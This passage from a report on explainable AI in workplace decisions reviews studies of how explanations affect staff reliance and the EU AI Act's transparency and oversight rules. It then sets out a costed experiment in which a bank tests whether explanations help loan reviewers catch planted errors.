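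DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment at a large fashion company with two models that advised employees on how much stock to send to each shop, one readable and the other opaque. When conditions were uncertain, employees accepted more of the opaque model's recommendations and performed better with it. MIT Sloan explains that the opaque model was harder to question. Employees who could see the readable model's workings sometimes rejected good advice because they overestimated how well they understood the process. Because the experiment compared two different models, it doesn't isolate the effect of adding an explanation to one of them.

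Explanations can also change what people believe about their work. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) studied laypeople playing an investment game and property professionals estimating the prices of German flats. Participants who saw which facts had driven a prediction changed their own views about which facts matter. They did so more readily when the explanation fitted their existing beliefs, so misconceptions could persist or build up. The changed views also carried over into related tasks, an effect a company would miss if it measured decisions only while the explanation was on the screen.

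Other workplace studies have measured opinions. BMW has an AI system that suggests how much of a repair bill the company should pay as a gesture of goodwill. In *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024) added explanations based on SHAP. They tested the explanations' faithfulness, then separately surveyed 23 people who used, built or scrutinised the system. The median respondent agreed that the explanation increased their trust, that they would follow the suggestion because of it, and that they could finish faster with it.

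Testing faithfulness separately was the right approach, and few companies seem to do it. But staff mostly preferred explanations written as text, which rank the facts without showing how much each one counted, so a test of the SHAP values doesn't fully cover what staff read. The survey also recorded what people expected to do, not whether their decisions improved. Haas and colleagues, two of whom worked for BMW, warn that higher trust may lead to overreliance, and suggest monitoring staff for signs that they always side with or always side against the system.

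Maathuis and colleagues (2026) began *Designing effective explainable AI*, a study set in financial services, by asking seven experts what an explanation should achieve. The experts gave the highest priority to helping people see how to change a decision (1.8 out of 2), and rated prompting users to look up or verify information almost as highly (1.7). Raising users' confidence ranked near the bottom (1.3).

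The evaluation that followed could not show whether any design met these aims. Three business-loan underwriters and three insurance consultants together compared 39 designs and rated them for qualities such as clarity, usefulness and trustworthiness, but an underwriter can find a chart clear without verifying anything. The ratings also depended on who gave them. The six users liked short visual explanations, while a compliance officer, a developer and two consultants often wanted fuller technical ones, so a company could largely determine which design won by choosing whom to ask.

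The factory and fashion company results probably differ because the factory workers could check the advice more easily. A worker can look where the heatmap points, compare the spot with a picture of an intact board, and see within seconds whether a part is missing. Fashion company employees could not check a forecast of next month's sales this way, so they could dispute the readable model's reasoning but could not find out whether it was right.

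### What the rules require

Regulators and standards bodies ask for more than satisfied users. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US standards agency NIST, sets out four voluntary principles and treats meaningfulness and accuracy as separate ones. An explanation is meaningful if the people who receive it can understand it, and accurate if it correctly reflects how the system produced its output, which this report calls faithfulness. The other two principles are that a system should give reasons for its outputs and that it should operate only within the limits of its knowledge. A staff survey can provide evidence of meaningfulness but not of accuracy.

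Article 13 of the EU's binding AI Act requires suppliers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can notice faults, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system, and override it. A bank that cited an override rate near zero as a success might have trouble showing that its oversight worked. Both articles apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027.

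As Maathuis and colleagues summarise it, Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an important decision about them rests mainly on AI output. The explanation must be clear enough to show what the decision was based on and to let them act on their legal rights. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from Articles 13 and 14, so it may not apply to lenders from the same date.

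EU lenders already have a similar duty under data protection law, as the Austrian phone customer's case (C-203/22) established. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that the contract was worth ten euros a month and that another firm, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, made the credit assessment. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice required a description of "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data the firm used and how. Neither handing over the algorithm nor describing every step of the calculation is enough.

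The words "actually applied" come close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. If the system had relied on Dana's postcode but the bank told her it had refused her because of her debts, the explanation would fail this test even if she was satisfied with it. An explanation that only an engineer could follow would also fail.

A lender could fully meet the duty and still leave Dana unsure whether the refusal was a mistake. SmarterArticles describes work by three researchers in Germany who show that the most popular explanation methods cannot, for mathematical reasons, show people whether a decision about them was wrong. Someone has to check that by comparing the lender's decisions with the right answers.

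### A test that a company could run

The bank can start by testing faithfulness, which takes staff time only to set up. The bank takes several hundred past applications, changes first the facts each explanation cites and then the facts it leaves out, and counts how often the recommendation reverses in each case. It should test the explanations as reviewers will see them. If they fail, the bank should fix them before testing whether they help anyone.

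The company then runs an experiment with its own reviewers, randomly assigning them to see either the AI's advice alone or the same advice with explanations. A third group should see explanations that cite randomly chosen facts, because random highlights did almost as well as real ones in the experiment on fake hotel reviews.

Each reviewer decides the same 100 old applications, 80 with correct recommendations and 20 with wrong ones. The bank creates the wrong ones by planting errors, such as an out-of-date debt figure or another customer's missed payments, so that it knows the right answer. Some errors should be visible from a faithful explanation and others only from the original records. If the real system is wrong far less than 20% of the time, reviewers may become more suspicious in the test than they would be at work. In that case, the bank should plant fewer errors and use more applications.

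The bank measures each group's discernment by recording how often it accepts right recommendations and, separately, how often it accepts wrong ones. It times every file from opening to final decision, including reading time and any later work on files that reviewers send back. Before the test starts, the bank writes down what result would lead it to drop the explanations, and it has someone whose pay doesn't depend on their adoption run the test.

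The number of reviewers the bank needs depends largely on how many wrong recommendations it plants for each one. Suppose reviewers with AI-only support accept half of the wrong recommendations, and the bank wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40%. If reviewers' underlying acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the bank needs about 55 reviewers per group when each sees 20 wrong recommendations. It needs about 114 per group when each sees only five, as in the Siemens experiment.

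Two groups of 55 reviewers would spend about 640 hours on the test if each file took three minutes with AI-only support and four with explanations. At £40 an hour, their time would cost roughly £26,000, excluding file preparation. A large lender can easily afford this. A lender with ten reviewers could reliably detect only a change of more than 30 points, so it would do better to run a joint test with other lenders or make an independent test a condition of buying the system. The smaller lender could also have each reviewer work both with and without explanations, in random order. This needs fewer people, but reviewers who start with explanations may keep the habits they formed when they later work without them.

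The bank then has to put a price on each kind of error. Suppose a repaid loan earns £750 on average and a default loses £5,500. Lending breaks even at a default risk of 12% (750 divided by 6,250), which is the bank's limit. If an explanation leads reviewers to approve six more applicants who repay and one more who defaults, the bank gains £4,500 and loses £5,500. It makes five fewer errors but is £1,000 worse off. This total leaves out the harm to applicants who are mistakenly refused, so the bank should report it alongside the number of each kind of error.

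### When nobody knows the right answer

Planted errors show only whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes the testers thought of, not whether the bank is refusing the right people. Even repayment records can't settle that for an individual. Dana's estimated risk is 18%, so refusing her follows the bank's policy, yet 82 in every 100 applicants like her would repay. If the bank counted each of those refusals as an error, it would call a sound policy wrong 82% of the time. It has to judge groups instead, by checking whether about 18% of people with an estimated risk of 18% default.

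To learn this about people it refuses, the bank would have to lend to some of them. On the figures above, a loan to someone with an 18% risk loses £375 on average. A trial of 400 such loans would cost about £150,000 and measure the default rate to within about four percentage points. Lending to 400 applicants just over the limit, with a risk of 13%, would cost only £25,000, or £62.50 each, but the bank would learn little about people like Dana. There is also an ethical objection to lending to people who may be unable to repay, and a regulator might share it.

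Some decisions, such as how much goodwill BMW should grant, never produce an outcome that shows whether they were correct. A company can instead have several experienced people decide the same cases without seeing the AI's suggestion, and use the cases where they agree as a reference. It can also give staff the same case twice with an irrelevant detail changed. If the two decisions conflict, at least one must be wrong. But experts may share a prejudice, and staff can be consistently wrong, so neither method replaces a known answer.

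Whatever reference it uses, the bank should repeat the test with new cases after a few months, because explanations may lose their effect once staff get used to them. This happened with people supervising a robot. In one session, staff should work without the AI, because Bauer and colleagues' results suggest that explanations can change how people judge cases on their own. Between tests, the bank could occasionally add a planted file to the ordinary queue and remove it before any decision reaches a customer. It should tell reviewers that such files exist and not use the results to discipline individuals, since reviewers who fear being caught out can protect themselves by refusing every application that looks odd.
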